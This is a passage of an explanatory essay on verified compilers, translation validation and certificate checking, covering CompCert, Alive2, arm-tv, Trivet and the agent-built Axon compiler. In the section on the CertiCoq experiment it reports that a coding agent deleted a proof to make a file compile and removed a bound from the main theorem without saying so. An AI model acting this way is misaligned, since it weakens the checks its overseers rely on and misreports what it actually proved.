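- The new program takes at least one step, with the same input and output, and the resulting states are related.
- The new program takes no step, the source step has no input or output, the new source state is related to the old target state, and the measure goes down.

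A whole number cannot go down forever, so the new program must eventually move. For the optimization that removes zeros, the measure can be the count of numbers, variables and plus signs still to evaluate, which falls by one at each step. No measure works for the faulty compiler, because the loop keeps returning to the same state, whose measure would have to be smaller than itself.

### Joining the passes

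The small compiler now has two passes, one that removes zeros and one that generates stack code. Each has its own simulation relation, so no proof has to relate x + 0 directly to a stack. The combined compiler runs the first pass, stops if that pass returns Error, and otherwise runs the second pass on the result. If both passes preserve behavior, so does the combination, for the same reason that chains of refinements do.

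This makes it worthwhile to keep passes small. An early version of CompCert assigned registers, moved values to and from the stack, and arranged function calls in a single pass. Splitting that pass in two simplified the proofs overall. But each intermediate language needs its own formal definition, usually of 300 to 600 lines.

### Size, effort and speed

The version of CompCert that Leroy describes took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, then called Coq. The compiler itself makes up 14 percent of those lines, the definitions of the languages 10 percent, and the proof 76 percent, which is more than five lines of proof for every line of compiler. Changing the compiler also takes a lot of work. Adapting the back end, the part that generates machine code, from PowerPC to ARM processors took three weeks, and reorganizing the proofs to accommodate both took another three.

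The compiled programs run at a reasonable speed. On 17 test programs, CompCert's code was more than twice as fast as unoptimized code from GCC 4.0.1, a standard C compiler of the time. It was 7 percent slower than GCC's code at the first level of optimization and 12 percent slower at the second. Leroy considers these tests too few for firm conclusions. He had to assemble them himself because standard benchmarks used C features that CompCert did not support.

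### Testing the verified compiler

A proof is about a mathematical model of a compiler, so it is reasonable to ask whether the real compiler has fewer bugs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) provided good evidence on this in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid undefined behavior and have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong.

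"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year study that reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert was no exception, but its errors lay outside the proof. It compiled this function to return 0 instead of 1:

```
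int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is a signed 0 or 1, so −1 is always smaller. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, which reads and simplifies C source. Partly in response, Leroy extended the proof to cover C's implicit conversions between integer types.

Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the 16-bit limit on a number inside certain instructions. CompCert could therefore generate an instruction that did not exist on the real processor, and the proof didn't rule this out because the model allowed it. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected the instruction.

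Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the middle stages of CompCert, though they found some there in every other compiler they tested. They spent about six processor-years looking for wrong-code errors in its development version. Their test generator, Csmith, did not produce floating-point arithmetic, recursion or function pointers, so the tests did not cover all of C. CompCert also performs fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM, which leaves fewer places for bugs. But this can't fully explain the result, because Csmith found nine wrong-code bugs in LLVM even with optimization turned off, so the proof very likely made a large difference.

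### Why CompCert checks its register allocator

Not every algorithm in CompCert has been proved correct. The compiler's intermediate code stores values in an unlimited number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few dozen registers. Two temporaries can share a register if the program never needs both values at the same time. The compiler draws a graph with a node for each temporary and an edge between any two that cannot share. It then "colors" the graph by giving each node a register or a stack slot, using different ones for nodes joined by an edge.

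Finding a good coloring is hard, and the algorithms that do it well rely on heuristics that are difficult to reason about, but a coloring is easy to check, mostly by looking at each edge once. CompCert therefore runs an unverified coloring program and passes its answer to a small verified checker. If the check fails, compilation stops with an error, which the preservation theorem allows, so a bug in the coloring program can prevent a program from compiling but can't produce wrong code.

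The rest of the pass has an ordinary simulation proof. Its relation requires a temporary to equal the contents of its register only if the program may still use the temporary's value. The more obvious relation, which requires this of every temporary, fails as soon as two temporaries share a register, because the second value overwrites the first.

*Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) took the idea further with a checker that compares the code before and after the whole pass, including any moves between registers and the stack. The checker is 350 lines long, and its proof is 900 lines. The original verified passes had needed 4,300 lines of proof, and proving the coloring algorithm as well would have brought the total above 10,000. Compiler writers can also replace the allocator without writing a new proof.

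In Rideau and Leroy's tests, the checker added 6 percent to compilation time and raised no false alarms. It also found several mistakes in one of their strategies for moving values to the stack. The checker could still reject a correct allocation, which could not happen with a fully proved allocator. According to an undated post from Inria, the French research institute where Leroy worked, the official release of CompCert did not yet use this checker.

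### A proof written by a coding agent

Three person-years is a lot of work for a compiler with few optimizations, and the tools that agents use change much faster than C compilers do. Language models may reduce the work. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes an experiment with CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq's own language. One of CertiCoq's passes names every intermediate result, so that `f(g(x))` becomes `let y = g(x) in f(y)`. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, wrote a 7,783-line correctness proof for this pass in about 96 hours.

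The agent had as a template a 5,294-line proof that human experts had spent several months writing for a related compiler pass. That pass gives each function an extra argument that describes what to do with its result. Paraskevopoulou first asked the agent to finish an abandoned proof of about 1,200 lines, but the agent got stuck repeating similar failed attempts. It succeeded after starting again with instructions to follow the human proof.

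It also had an expert supervisor, who sent 114 prompts over five days. Many of them only told the agent to continue or which lemma to prove next, but others were essential:

- The agent's first version of the main theorem did not allow for code that runs after the translated expression. Without this, results about the parts of an expression cannot be combined into a result about the whole. The agent corrected the theorem when Paraskevopoulou pointed this out.
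- For a few of the hardest cases, Paraskevopoulou described the idea of the proof in ordinary English.
- When the agent made a file compile by deleting a proof, Paraskevopoulou told it to put the proof back.
- Near the end of one file, Paraskevopoulou corrected two proof commands by hand.

The most serious problem involved programs that run forever. The human proof handles them by counting steps and showing that the compiled program takes at least as many as the source. The naming pass can reduce the number of steps, because CertiCoq counts three steps for applying one variable to another before translation and two after. The agent could not prove the bound, so it removed the bound from the theorem without saying so. Paraskevopoulou discovered this only while working on the final theorems. Rocq had accepted the proof because it was a valid proof of the weaker statement.

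The agent later explained the obstacle and produced a counterexample, but it could not repair the argument, so the finished theorem covers only programs that terminate. Like the relaxed diagram above, it does not rule out a compiler that turns a program that runs forever into one that returns an answer. Paraskevopoulou believes counting steps differently would solve the problem.

Comparing 96 hours with several months exaggerates the time saved. The experts had to invent the method of proof, while the agent adapted it, and Paraskevopoulou did not record the human hours spent on supervision. Even so, an earlier attempt to write this proof by hand had been set aside as too complex and time-consuming. The experiment is good evidence that a second, similar proof can take much less effort than the first, at least when an expert is available to read the theorem statements. It provides little evidence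 about proofs with no close model to follow.

### A fixed menu of refactorings

A self-rewriting agent could use verified transformations without being verified itself. Its developers could give it a menu of refactorings, each with a proof like CompCert's. These might include renaming a variable, moving repeated code into a function, or deleting a computation whose result is never used. The agent would choose a refactoring and where to apply it, and a tool would make the edit or return an error, for instance if the new name was already taken. Since each proof would cover every program and every choice, individual edits would need no certificates. A poor choice could make the code slower or uglier but could not introduce wrong behavior.

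The agent could make only changes that someone had already written and proved correct. It could replace insertion sort with merge sort if that replacement were among them, but if it wrote its own merge sort, no existing theorem would cover the new code. The language model itself can't be proved correct, because models sometimes change a program's behavior when they refactor it.

Each new edit on the menu needs a proof, which requires a formal definition of the programming language. CompCert's definition of its C subset is 1,100 lines long. The CertiCoq experiment suggests that adding a refactoring similar to an existing one might take days instead of months. A menu is therefore practical only for edits that an agent repeats often.

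For free-form edits, the register allocator is a better model. *A formally verified compiler back-end* proves that an unverified transformer followed by a verified checker counts as a verified compiler. If the old and new programs are in the same language, the system can keep the old program when the check fails instead of stopping with an error. An agent could replace the transformer, but the checker's task would be much harder because the two programs it compares may have little structure in common.

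## Translation validation: checking one rewrite at a time

CompCert checks the output of its register allocator instead of proving the allocator correct. Translation validation does the same for a whole compiler. The program that makes the changes stays unverified, and a second program, the validator, compares each output with its input. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman described the idea in *Translation Validation* (1998), and Necula applied it to an optimizing compiler in 2000.

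A validator's result covers only one pair of programs, but the new program can come from a compiler, a person or a language model. The method also suits compilers that are too large to verify. In *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, Lopes and Regehr describe the choice between writing a new compiler designed for proof, as Leroy did, and keeping an existing one with a weaker guarantee. They chose the second option for LLVM, which compiles languages including C, C++, Rust and Swift, and had about 2.6 million lines of C++ in 2021.

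### An average that overflows

Suppose a function returns the average of two numbers, rounded down, and someone proposes to replace its code:

```
old:  (a + b) / 2
new:  (a AND b) + ((a XOR b) >> 1)
```

AND keeps the 1s that both binary numbers have in the same place, XOR keeps the 1s that only one of them has, and `>> 1` shifts the digits one place right, which halves the number and rounds down. A 1 that both numbers have counts twice in their sum, and a 1 that only one has counts once, so a + b = 2(a AND b) + (a XOR b). Halving both sides gives the new code. For 6 and 3, which are 110 and 011 in binary, AND gives 2 and XOR gives 5. Half of 5, rounded down, is 2, so the result is 2 + 2 = 4, which is the average of 6 and 3 rounded down.

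Now let a and b be 8-bit unsigned integers, which run from 0 to 255, with sums that wrap around to 0 after 255. A validator treats a and b as unknowns, writes the result of each function as a formula, and has an SMT solver look for values that satisfy

```
(a + b) / 2  ≠  (a AND b) + ((a XOR b) >> 1)
```

The solver can turn this into a problem about true-or-false variables, one for each of the 16 bits of a and b and more for the carries. One solution is a = b = 200. In the old code, 200 + 200 = 400 wraps around to 144, and half of that is 72. In the new code, 200 AND 200 is 200 and 200 XOR 200 is 0, so the result is 200. The validator rejects the rewrite and reports this input as a counterexample.

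If the function's callers only ever pass numbers whose sum is at most 255, the validator can add that assumption:

```
a + b ≤ 255 without wrapping, and
(a + b) / 2  ≠  (a AND b) + ((a XOR b) >> 1)
```

No values satisfy both lines, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This amounts to an automatic proof that the two functions agree on every pair of 8-bit numbers whose sum fits in 8 bits.

The rewrite that the validator rejected fixes a bug. The average of 200 and 200 is 200, but the old code gave a different answer. The old code is wrong for 32,640 of the 65,536 possible pairs, and the new code is right for each of those. The rejection is still correct, because the validator checks whether the new code behaves the same as the old code. Accepting the fix would require a specification of what an average is.

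### How Alive2 compares two functions

The best-known validator for LLVM is Alive2 (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021). It compares functions in LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), the language LLVM uses between source code and machine code, and requires no changes to the compiler.

In LLVM IR, a flag on the addition can express the assumption about the average. An addition marked "no unsigned wrap" produces poison, a delayed form of undefined behavior, when the sum does not fit. Dividing by zero is immediately undefined behavior, but a poison value affects only the results computed from it until the program does something that needs a real value, such as branching on it. The compiler can therefore move a computation earlier, before the program is known to need the result, without making the whole program undefined.

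With the flag, the old function returns poison when both arguments are 200, while the new one returns 200. LLVM lets a compiler replace poison with any value, so the rewrite is a refinement. The reverse rewrite is not a refinement, because it would turn a well-defined 200 into poison.

Comparing two numbers is therefore not enough. Alive2 represents each value as a number together with a flag that marks it as poison, and the solver may choose poison for a function's arguments too. For functions that always do the same thing on the same input, the condition to check is

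for every input I: old(I) ⊒ new(I)

where ⊒ holds if the two outcomes match, or if the old one is less defined than the new one. The solver searches for an input that breaks this condition. To make the search easier and the error messages clearer, Alive2 splits it into several queries. It checks, for instance, that the new function has undefined behavior only where the old one does, that it returns poison only where the old one does, that the results are equal wherever the old result is well defined, and that the new function leaves memory in an acceptable state.

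Some functions can return different results for the same input. LLVM has a second kind of bad value, called undef, which may take a different value each time the program reads it. If a is undef, 2 × a is always even, but a + a can be odd, so replacing the first with the second adds a behavior. To show that such a rewrite is wrong, Alive2 must find an input for which the new function can produce an output that the old function cannot. This requires ruling out every possible choice of undef values in the old function, which makes the search harder, and the solver sometimes gives up. According to Liao and colleagues, LLVM has since deprecated undef.

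When the solver finds no counterexample, Alive2 reports that the rewrite seems to be correct. That verdict depends on the solver, Z3, in which Lopes and colleagues found six soundness bugs while developing Alive2.

### Bugs in a compiler that passes its tests

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests, which include about 36,000 functions that test transformations of IR. LLVM normally passes all of them. But Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that many of these tests only look for an expected pattern in the output, such as a shift instruction in place of a division. Alive2 ignores the expected pattern and checks whether the output refines the input.

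Alive2 found 121 violations, of which 15 were its own bugs or tests meant to fail under such a tool. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 bugs to LLVM's developers, and 28 of them had fixes by the time the paper appeared.

One bug involved a sum of four signed 8-bit numbers, a + b + c + d, in which every addition had a flag that makes overflow produce poison. LLVM rearranged it as (a + c) + (b + d) so that one vector instruction could do both additions in parentheses. With a = c = 100 and b = d = −100, the original sum's intermediate results are 0 and 100, and it returns 0 without overflowing. The rearranged version starts with 100 + 100, which exceeds the maximum of 127, so it returns poison instead of 0. The developers fixed the bug by dropping the flag from the new additions.

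Some of the violations came from disagreement about what LLVM IR means. Its official definition is a document in English, and it was vague about how `select`, a common instruction, handles poison. Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible rules and found that different parts of the compiler implemented different ones, which led to wrong code in practice. A validator can't settle such a disagreement because it needs a definition before it can compare anything, so the developers had to agree on a rule. The work on Alive2 led to eight changes to the official definition.

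Results on ordinary software were more modest. Lopes and colleagues compiled five C programs, including the SQLite database, and had Alive2 check about 24,000 pairs of functions that LLVM had changed. Their results, added together, show that Alive2 proved about 22 percent of the pairs correct and found 84 violations. It ran out of time or memory on about a quarter of the pairs, and just over half used a feature it did not support, such as function pointers. Most of the violations came from one faulty transformation.

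These figures reflect Alive2's policy of avoiding false alarms, which soon drive users away. When a feature is only partly supported and Alive2 cannot determine whether a violation is real, it reports what blocked the check instead of an error. This suits compiler developers, who are looking for bugs. But on this evidence, a system that kept the old code after every inconclusive check would reject most rewrites.

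### From LLVM IR to machine code

Alive2 compares two functions in the same language, but the last stage of a compiler, the back end, turns LLVM IR into machine code. Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025), in *Translation Validation for LLVM’s AArch64 Backend*, extended Alive2 to this stage for 64-bit ARM processors, the kind found in most phones. Their tool, arm-tv, translates the machine code back:

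1. LLVM compiles a function to ARM code.
2. arm-tv replaces each ARM instruction with LLVM IR that has the same effect. It also creates variables to stand for the processor's registers, flags and stack.
3. LLVM's optimizer simplifies the result, which can be very long. A function of two ARM instructions became 313 IR instructions before this step.
4. A modified version of Alive2 checks that the result refines the original function.

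The translation from ARM back to LLVM must not introduce undefined behavior. ARM's division instruction returns 0 when the divisor is 0, but LLVM's is undefined, so arm-tv has to check for the undefined cases before dividing, which turns one ARM instruction into nine LLVM instructions. Berger and colleagues tried several existing translators and found none that preserved refinement. arm-tv also gives an arbitrary value to every register that the function should not rely on, so the solver can search for a value that exposes a mistake.

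Berger and colleagues used arm-tv to find 45 bugs that made LLVM's ARM back end produce wrong code, 39 of which the developers have fixed. One bug affected a function that loads 16 bytes from memory, replaces the byte at position i, and stores all 16 again. LLVM compiled this to a single instruction that writes one byte at address p + i, where p is the start of the 16 bytes. This optimization is correct as long as i is below 16. Under LLVM's rules, a larger i turns the 16 bytes into poison, so they may hold anything afterwards, but nothing else in memory may change. The compiled code wrote outside those 16 bytes, which an attacker who controlled i might have been able to exploit. LLVM now keeps only the lowest four bits of i before writing.

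As with the reordered sort routine, ordinary tests would probably miss this bug. A related bug, which read a byte from the wrong place instead of writing one, is even harder to notice.

In another case, arm-tv itself had to change. Two modes of the back end relied on different assumptions about how a caller widens a one-bit argument to 32 bits, and the written rules did not specify which was correct. arm-tv used one mode's assumption, so it flagged code from the other mode as wrong. After discussion, LLVM's developers chose the flagged mode's interpretation.

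Randomly generated or mutated programs exposed most of the 45 bugs. Berger and colleagues found none using SPEC CPU 2017, a standard collection of real software. This is mildly reassuring about everyday code, but arm-tv reached its ten-minute limit on 40 percent of the SPEC functions, compared with 3.1 percent of those in LLVM's unit tests. SPEC functions tend to be larger and use pointers heavily.

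### Loops, up to a bound

A solver needs a formula of fixed size, but a loop may run any number of times. Alive2 therefore copies the body of each loop a chosen number of times and excludes inputs that would make the loop run longer. If the solver finds no counterexample, that result covers only the remaining inputs. For example, if Alive2 compared insertion sort with merge sort using eight copies of each loop body, it would prove nothing about arrays of twenty elements.

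Raising the bound makes the formulas larger. In Lopes and colleagues' tests, the number of functions proved correct fell as the bound rose, because more checks ran out of time or memory. Yet some changes need a high bound for the check to be useful. If one round of the new loop does the work of 32 rounds of the old one, comparing two rounds of the new loop requires 64 copies of the old loop's body.

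Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on 36 randomly chosen known LLVM bugs, and it detected 29. Of the seven it missed, five involved memory that a called function could modify, one involved an infinite loop, and one appeared only after about 65,000 iterations of a loop. Loops were therefore not the main reason for the misses in this sample. But compiler bugs often concern a few instructions, and code that an agent rewrites may depend on loops much more.

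### Vector code written by GPT-4

*LLM-Vectorizer* (2024) was the first large test of a validator on code written by a language model. Taneja, Laird and colleagues asked GPT-4 to vectorize 149 loops from a standard benchmark. Many processors can apply one instruction to eight integers at once, and vectorizing a loop means rewriting it to handle eight elements per iteration. Compilers do this automatically when they can establish that it is safe, but they often can't.

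Taneja and colleagues first ran the old and new versions of each loop on random arrays and compared the results. With up to 100 attempts per loop, GPT-4 produced a version that passed this test for 125 of the 149 loops. The researchers then compiled both versions to LLVM IR and had Alive2 compare them. Alive2 alone decided only 43 of the 125. Simplifying the old loop before compilation, using the fact that it would run a multiple of eight times, allowed Alive2 to decide another 46. For loops in which each iteration touches only its own elements, they checked the eight positions separately, which decided five more.

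| Outcome | Loops | Share of 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent within the bound | 57 | 38.2% |
| Refuted by random tests | 24 | 16.1% |
| Refuted by Alive2 after passing the tests | 37 | 24.8% |
| Undecided | 31 | 20.8% |

Nearly a third of the versions that passed the tests were therefore wrong. In one loop, the old code read from an array `c` only when a condition failed, while GPT-4's version always read eight elements of `c`. This could cause undefined behavior that random tests were unlikely to reveal.

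The 57 proofs assume that the number of loop iterations is a multiple of the vector width and that the arrays do not overlap in memory. The second assumption matters for a loop that sets `a[i] = b[i] + 1`. If `b` starts one element before `a`, each iteration of the old loop reads the value that the previous iteration wrote, but the vector version reads eight values before writing any. A caller that passes arrays that overlap this way would get different results from the two versions despite the proof.

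The proofs also cover only one round of the vector loop. One of the benchmark loops multiplies successive elements by 2, 4, 6 and so on. A correct vector version starts with the multipliers 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16, and adds 16 to each after every round. A version that added the wrong number would still handle the first eight elements correctly, so a check of one round would accept it. A test on a longer array would reveal the error. Because the tests and the bounded proofs catch different mistakes, Taneja and colleagues were right to require both.

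GPT-4 is several generations old, so its error rate is mainly of historical interest. The 31 undecided cases depend more on the checker than on the model, and a better model would not remove them.

### Fixed widths and hard arithmetic

Alive2 also requires a fixed bit width for each integer, so the proof about the average holds only for 8-bit numbers. A rewrite that is correct at one width can be wrong at another. For example, replacing `x AND 255` with `x` is correct for 8-bit numbers, but if x is a 16-bit number equal to 300, the original gives 44 and the replacement gives 300. Checking each width separately takes many queries, especially if a rewrite involves integers of several widths.

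Even at a single width, some arithmetic is too hard for the solver. For unsigned integers, dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y again never gives more than x, so a compiler may replace the test `(x / y) * y <= x` with "true". Liao and colleagues report that Alive2 had not confirmed this for 32-bit numbers after two hours. The solver turns multiplication and division into large circuits of true-or-false variables, in which the simple algebra is no longer visible. More time does not help much. When Lopes and colleagues raised the solver's limit from one minute to five on their five C programs, the number of pairs proved correct went up by less than 5 percent.

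Alive2 also cannot check refactoring that moves code between functions, because it checks each function separately. For example, it cannot check a change in which an agent pulls repeated code out into a new function.

### A proof with gaps for a model to fill

Lean proofs can avoid the limits on widths and loops. Trivet, a system by Liao and colleagues, divides the work of writing them between an ordinary program and a language model, GPT-5.5. For each rewrite, it runs two branches in parallel, one to prove refinement and one to refute it, and stops when the Lean kernel accepts a proof from either.

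In the refinement branch, the ordinary program writes most of the proof, which Liao and colleagues call a scaffold. It looks for every operation that could cause undefined behavior or poison, and splits the proof into cases accordingly. For the average, with the no-wrap flag on the old addition, there would be three:

- If a or b is poison, the old function returns poison. The new one contains nothing that could cause immediate undefined behavior, so refinement holds.
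- If a + b does not fit, the old function again returns poison, and refinement holds for the same reason.
- Otherwise the old result is well defined, and the two results must be equal.

The scaffold would prove the first two cases by itself and leave a gap in the third. To fill it, the model would have to prove that (a + b)/2 equals (a AND b) + ((a XOR b) >> 1) whenever the sum fits, for every width of two bits or more. This follows from the identity between sums, AND and XOR. If the new function had its own operations that could produce poison, the scaffold would leave further gaps, where the model would have to prove that those operations never produce poison when the old result is well defined.

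In the counterexample branch, the model proposes only widths and inputs. For the average without the flag, a width of 8 and a = b = 200 would give a counterexample. The ordinary program then builds a proof in which Lean computes both results and confirms that they violate refinement. If the attempt fails, the model is given the error messages and tries again, up to five times.

The 148 rewrites in Liao and colleagues' test came from LLVM's repository, and Trivet had two hours for each.

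| Rewrites | Number | Decided by Trivet | Decided by Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, fixed width | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Valid, any width | 30 | 30 | not supported |
| Invalid, fixed width | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Invalid, any width | 30 | 30 | not supported |
| Valid, with a loop | 14 | 14 | not tested |
| Invalid, with a loop | 14 | 13 | not tested |

Alive2 would do better on a typical sample than in this comparison, because Liao and colleagues chose half of the fixed-width rewrites from those Alive2 could not decide within ten seconds. On the 15 easier valid ones, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet took about eight minutes. On the 15 harder ones, Alive2 proved 5 in two hours and Trivet proved all 15, each in 21 minutes or less. A sensible system would try the solver first and use the language model when the solver times out.

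To measure what the scaffold contributes, Liao and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 write complete proofs without it. The model succeeded on 121 of the 148 rewrites, 26 fewer than with the scaffold. Where both versions proved a loop-free rewrite valid, the scaffold cut the average time from 51 minutes to 12 and the average cost from $13.23 to $1.47. The cost of counterexamples fell from $3.15 to 8 cents. So the model could do most of this work alone, and the scaffold's main benefit was to greatly reduce the cost. Paying $1.47 per proof is trivial for an optimization that a compiler will apply to millions of programs, but it adds up for an agent that makes thousands of small edits.

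The one rewrite that Trivet could not decide replaced a loop that adds x to a running total n times with the multiplication x × n. The arithmetic is right for all numbers, but if x is poison and n is 0, the old code never uses x and returns 0, while the new code multiplies poison by 0 and returns poison. The model used up its five attempts in about five minutes without finding this case. Alive2's solver would at least have included it in its search, because Alive2 allows every argument to be poison.

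### Which loops Trivet can handle

Trivet's loop proofs hold for any number of iterations, but only for one kind of rewrite. The old function must consist of an entry, a single loop with no branches, and an exit. The new function must have no loop. In one example, the old code divides n by a, then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result. The new code computes n / (a × b) directly. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the old code starts from 33 and subtracts 4 eight times, and the new code computes 100 / 12, which is also 8 after rounding down.

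The proof needs a loop invariant, as in proof-carrying code, and the model has to find it. If x is the number still left and q is the count so far, the invariant here is

q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a × b)⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At the start, q is 0 and x is 33, so the left side is 0 + 8. After one subtraction it is 1 + 7. When x falls below b, the second term is 0 and q is the answer. The model must also show that a × b does not overflow, which follows from an assumption in the old code.

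For one loop of a known shape, the scaffold can always leave the same gaps: the invariant, a proof that it holds at the start, and a proof that each round preserves it. Other arrangements of loops would need different gaps, which Liao and colleagues leave to future work. Trivet also does not yet handle memory or floating-point numbers. It cannot check the replacement of insertion sort with merge sort, because both routines contain loops and both write to an array. A proof would need an invariant that relates two quite different ways of rearranging the same data, and a validator given only the two finished programs has to work out that invariant itself. The program that made the change may already have that invariant and could supply it as part of a certificate.

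## Certificates written by the program that makes the change

An optimizer that replaces a variable with the number 3 has normally established that the variable is always 3 at that point. In *Credible Compilation*, Rinard (1999) proposed that the optimizer record this fact. A credible compiler outputs a certificate with each transformed program, and a checker uses the certificate to check that the new program gives the same results as the old one. If the check fails, the compiler discards the new program and continues with the old one.

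Credible compilation lets an optimizer work in any way, as long as it can justify its output, whereas verifying a compiler restricts its developers to algorithms they can prove correct. Rinard expected this freedom to let people build compilers with optimizers written by strangers, or with optimizers that work only on common cases. They could even write "speculative" transformations, which make a change without analyzing whether it is legal and rely on the checker to reject the bad ones. Edits by a language model are speculative in much the same way.

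### A dead assignment and its certificate

The program on the left adds 3 to `i` until it reaches `n`:

```
old program                        new program
A1: k = 3
A2: i = 0                          B1: i = 0
A3: if i >= n, go to A5            B2: if i >= n, go to B4
A4: i = i + 3, then go to A3       B3: i = i + 3, then go to B2
A5: return i                       B4: return i
```

Line A4 originally read `i = i + k`, and an earlier optimization replaced `k` with 3. The certificate for that change needed the invariant that k = 3 at A2, A3 and A4. To confirm the invariant at A3, the checker examines the two lines that lead there, A2 and A4. Neither changes `k`, so if `k` is 3 at those lines, it is also 3 at A3.

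After that change nothing reads `k`, which makes A1 a dead assignment, and a second optimization removes it. A certificate for the removal, in the form that Rinard's later compiler uses, has four parts:

- **Invariants of each program on its own.** This removal needs none. If A1 were `k = a / b`, in a language where dividing by zero stops the program with an error, the certificate would have to include the invariant that `b` is not 0 there. Otherwise the new program could carry on where the old one stopped.
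- **A map between program points.** It pairs B1 with A1, B2 with A3, B3 with A4, and B4 with A5.
- **Relations between the variables at each pair.** The value of `n` is the same in both programs at every pair, and the value of `i` is the same at every pair except the first. The certificate claims nothing about `k`.
- **A path through the old program for each step of the new one.** The step from B1 to B2 corresponds to the path A1, A2, A3. Every other step corresponds to a single old step.

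The checker then has to confirm the following:

1. The programs start at a matched pair, and the relations hold there. At B1 and A1 the only relation concerns `n`, which is an input and therefore the same in both.
2. Every step preserves the relations. From B1 to B2, the new program sets `i` to 0. On the corresponding path, the old program sets `k` to 3 and `i` to 0, so `i` is the same in both. From B3 to B2, both programs add 3 to `i`.
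3. Both programs take the same branches. The new program goes from B2 to B4 only if `i >= n`. Since `i` and `n` have the same values in the old program, it goes from A3 to A5.
4. The programs end at a matched pair with the same result. B4 and A5 both return `i`.
5. The new program cannot run forever while the old one stands still. This could happen if a loop in the new program consisted entirely of steps matched with empty paths. Here every new step corresponds to at least one old step.

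Together these checks make up a simulation proof like CompCert's, but only for one pair of programs. Each check involves only a few instructions, and the checker never has to search for an invariant.

The fifth check deals with a problem that credible compilation had from the start. Rinard's 1999 definition requires every run of the old program that finishes to have a matching run of the new one, so any new program is acceptable if the old one never finishes. Rinard and Marinov's *Credible Compilation with Pointers* reversed the direction, requiring every finishing run of the new program to have a match in the old one, but this accepts any new program that never finishes. Rinard had suggested requiring both directions, although his logic could not prove that a loop ends.

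Certificates of this form suit edits that keep most of a program's structure. Each step of the new program corresponds to a fixed path through the old one, and a fixed path cannot represent a loop whose number of iterations depends on the input. Replacing insertion sort with merge sort would need a more expressive format, both because of such loops and because the two arrays generally differ until both routines finish, which leaves few useful points to pair.

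### Axon, a compiler written by a coding agent

*Crellvm* (Kang, Kim and colleagues) applied credible compilation with a verified checker to LLVM, mainly to find bugs. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that runs such a checker every time it optimizes a program. Claude Code wrote all of Axon in 34 days under Rinard's supervision, including its source language definition and correctness proofs. Rinard did not read the optimizers or the verified code.

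Axon's source language resembles a small Fortran. It has integers, floating-point numbers, Booleans, one-dimensional arrays, `if` and `while`, but no procedures. The compiler breaks a program into simple instructions, runs nine optimizations on them, and generates code for ARM processors. Simulation proofs cover the first and last of these steps. The optimizers are unverified, but each must produce a certificate that the verified checker accepts. The parser and the program that prints the final assembly code are neither verified nor checked.

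Rinard divided the work this way because the two verified translations are simple and rarely change. Optimizers change often, and many rely on analyses that require a large body of theory to prove correct. He also wanted to prove that Axon compiles every well-formed program, which rules out a compiler that always reports an error. If the code generator relied on certificates, a rejected certificate would leave Axon with nothing to output, whereas Axon still has the unoptimized program when the checker rejects an optimization.

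The checker has about 1,000 lines of code, and its correctness proof has over 4,500. All the optimizers together have about 1,350 lines, roughly half of which produce certificates. The checker and its proof are together about four times as long as the optimizers, but this is worthwhile because the same checker works for every optimizer, including later versions of each.

The agent wrote the first checker on day 1, from a prompt that sketched the parts of a certificate and cited the 1999 report. It had a correctness proof for the checker by day 6, though new language features kept requiring updates. The agent spent most of its running time searching for proofs. Because new features arrived faster than their proofs, the compiler as a whole was unverified for most of the project. The gap was much smaller for the optimizers, because the agent could write working certificate generators much faster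 than proofs.

### An unsound optimizer that does no harm

One of Axon's optimizers moves constant assignments out of loops, so that the program performs them once instead of in every iteration. An early version assumed that if a loop assigns a constant to a variable, the variable has that value throughout the loop. This is wrong for a loop that sets `k` to 3 and later to 5. The optimizer transformed such loops and put the false invariant `k = 3` in the certificate. The checker rejected the certificate because the invariant does not hold after `k` is set to 5, so the program kept its original loop.

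Usually the loop gives the variable only one value, so the invariant is true and the certificate passes. The compiler can therefore use this optimizer safely even though it is wrong in general. Its bug leaves unusual loops somewhat slower but never produces wrong code.

Rinard encountered three causes of rejection during the project:

- **The optimization was wrong**, as with the loop that assigns two constants.
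- **The optimization was right but its certificate was wrong.** When an early version of the dead-assignment optimizer removed an assignment, its certificate still claimed that the variable had the assigned value. In the example above, this would mean claiming that `k` is 3 in the new program, which never sets it.
- **The optimization and certificate were both right, but the checker was too limited.** At first the checker could handle comparisons with a variable on the left, such as `i < 10`, but not with a constant on the left and a variable on the right, such as `10 > i`. The loop optimizer's certificates led to comparisons of the unsupported kind.

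Somebody has to investigate each rejection to find out which of these has happened. Repairing an optimizer or its certificates involves only unverified code. Extending the checker also means extending its proof, and making the loop optimizer's certificates pass took from day 22 to day 24.

### A faster register allocator without a new proof

Axon's register allocator, which also relies on certificates, chooses which values to leave in memory when registers run out. A poor choice slows the program but does not change its results. Rinard asked the agent to study the generated code and suggest improvements, and it proposed a new rule for making this choice. It implemented the rule within several minutes and spent most of the next hour compiling and running benchmarks. The new rule made programs up to 1.85 times as fast.

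As with CompCert's allocator, nobody had to change a proof, because the checker would have rejected any faulty allocation. Rinard did not read the code before or after the update.

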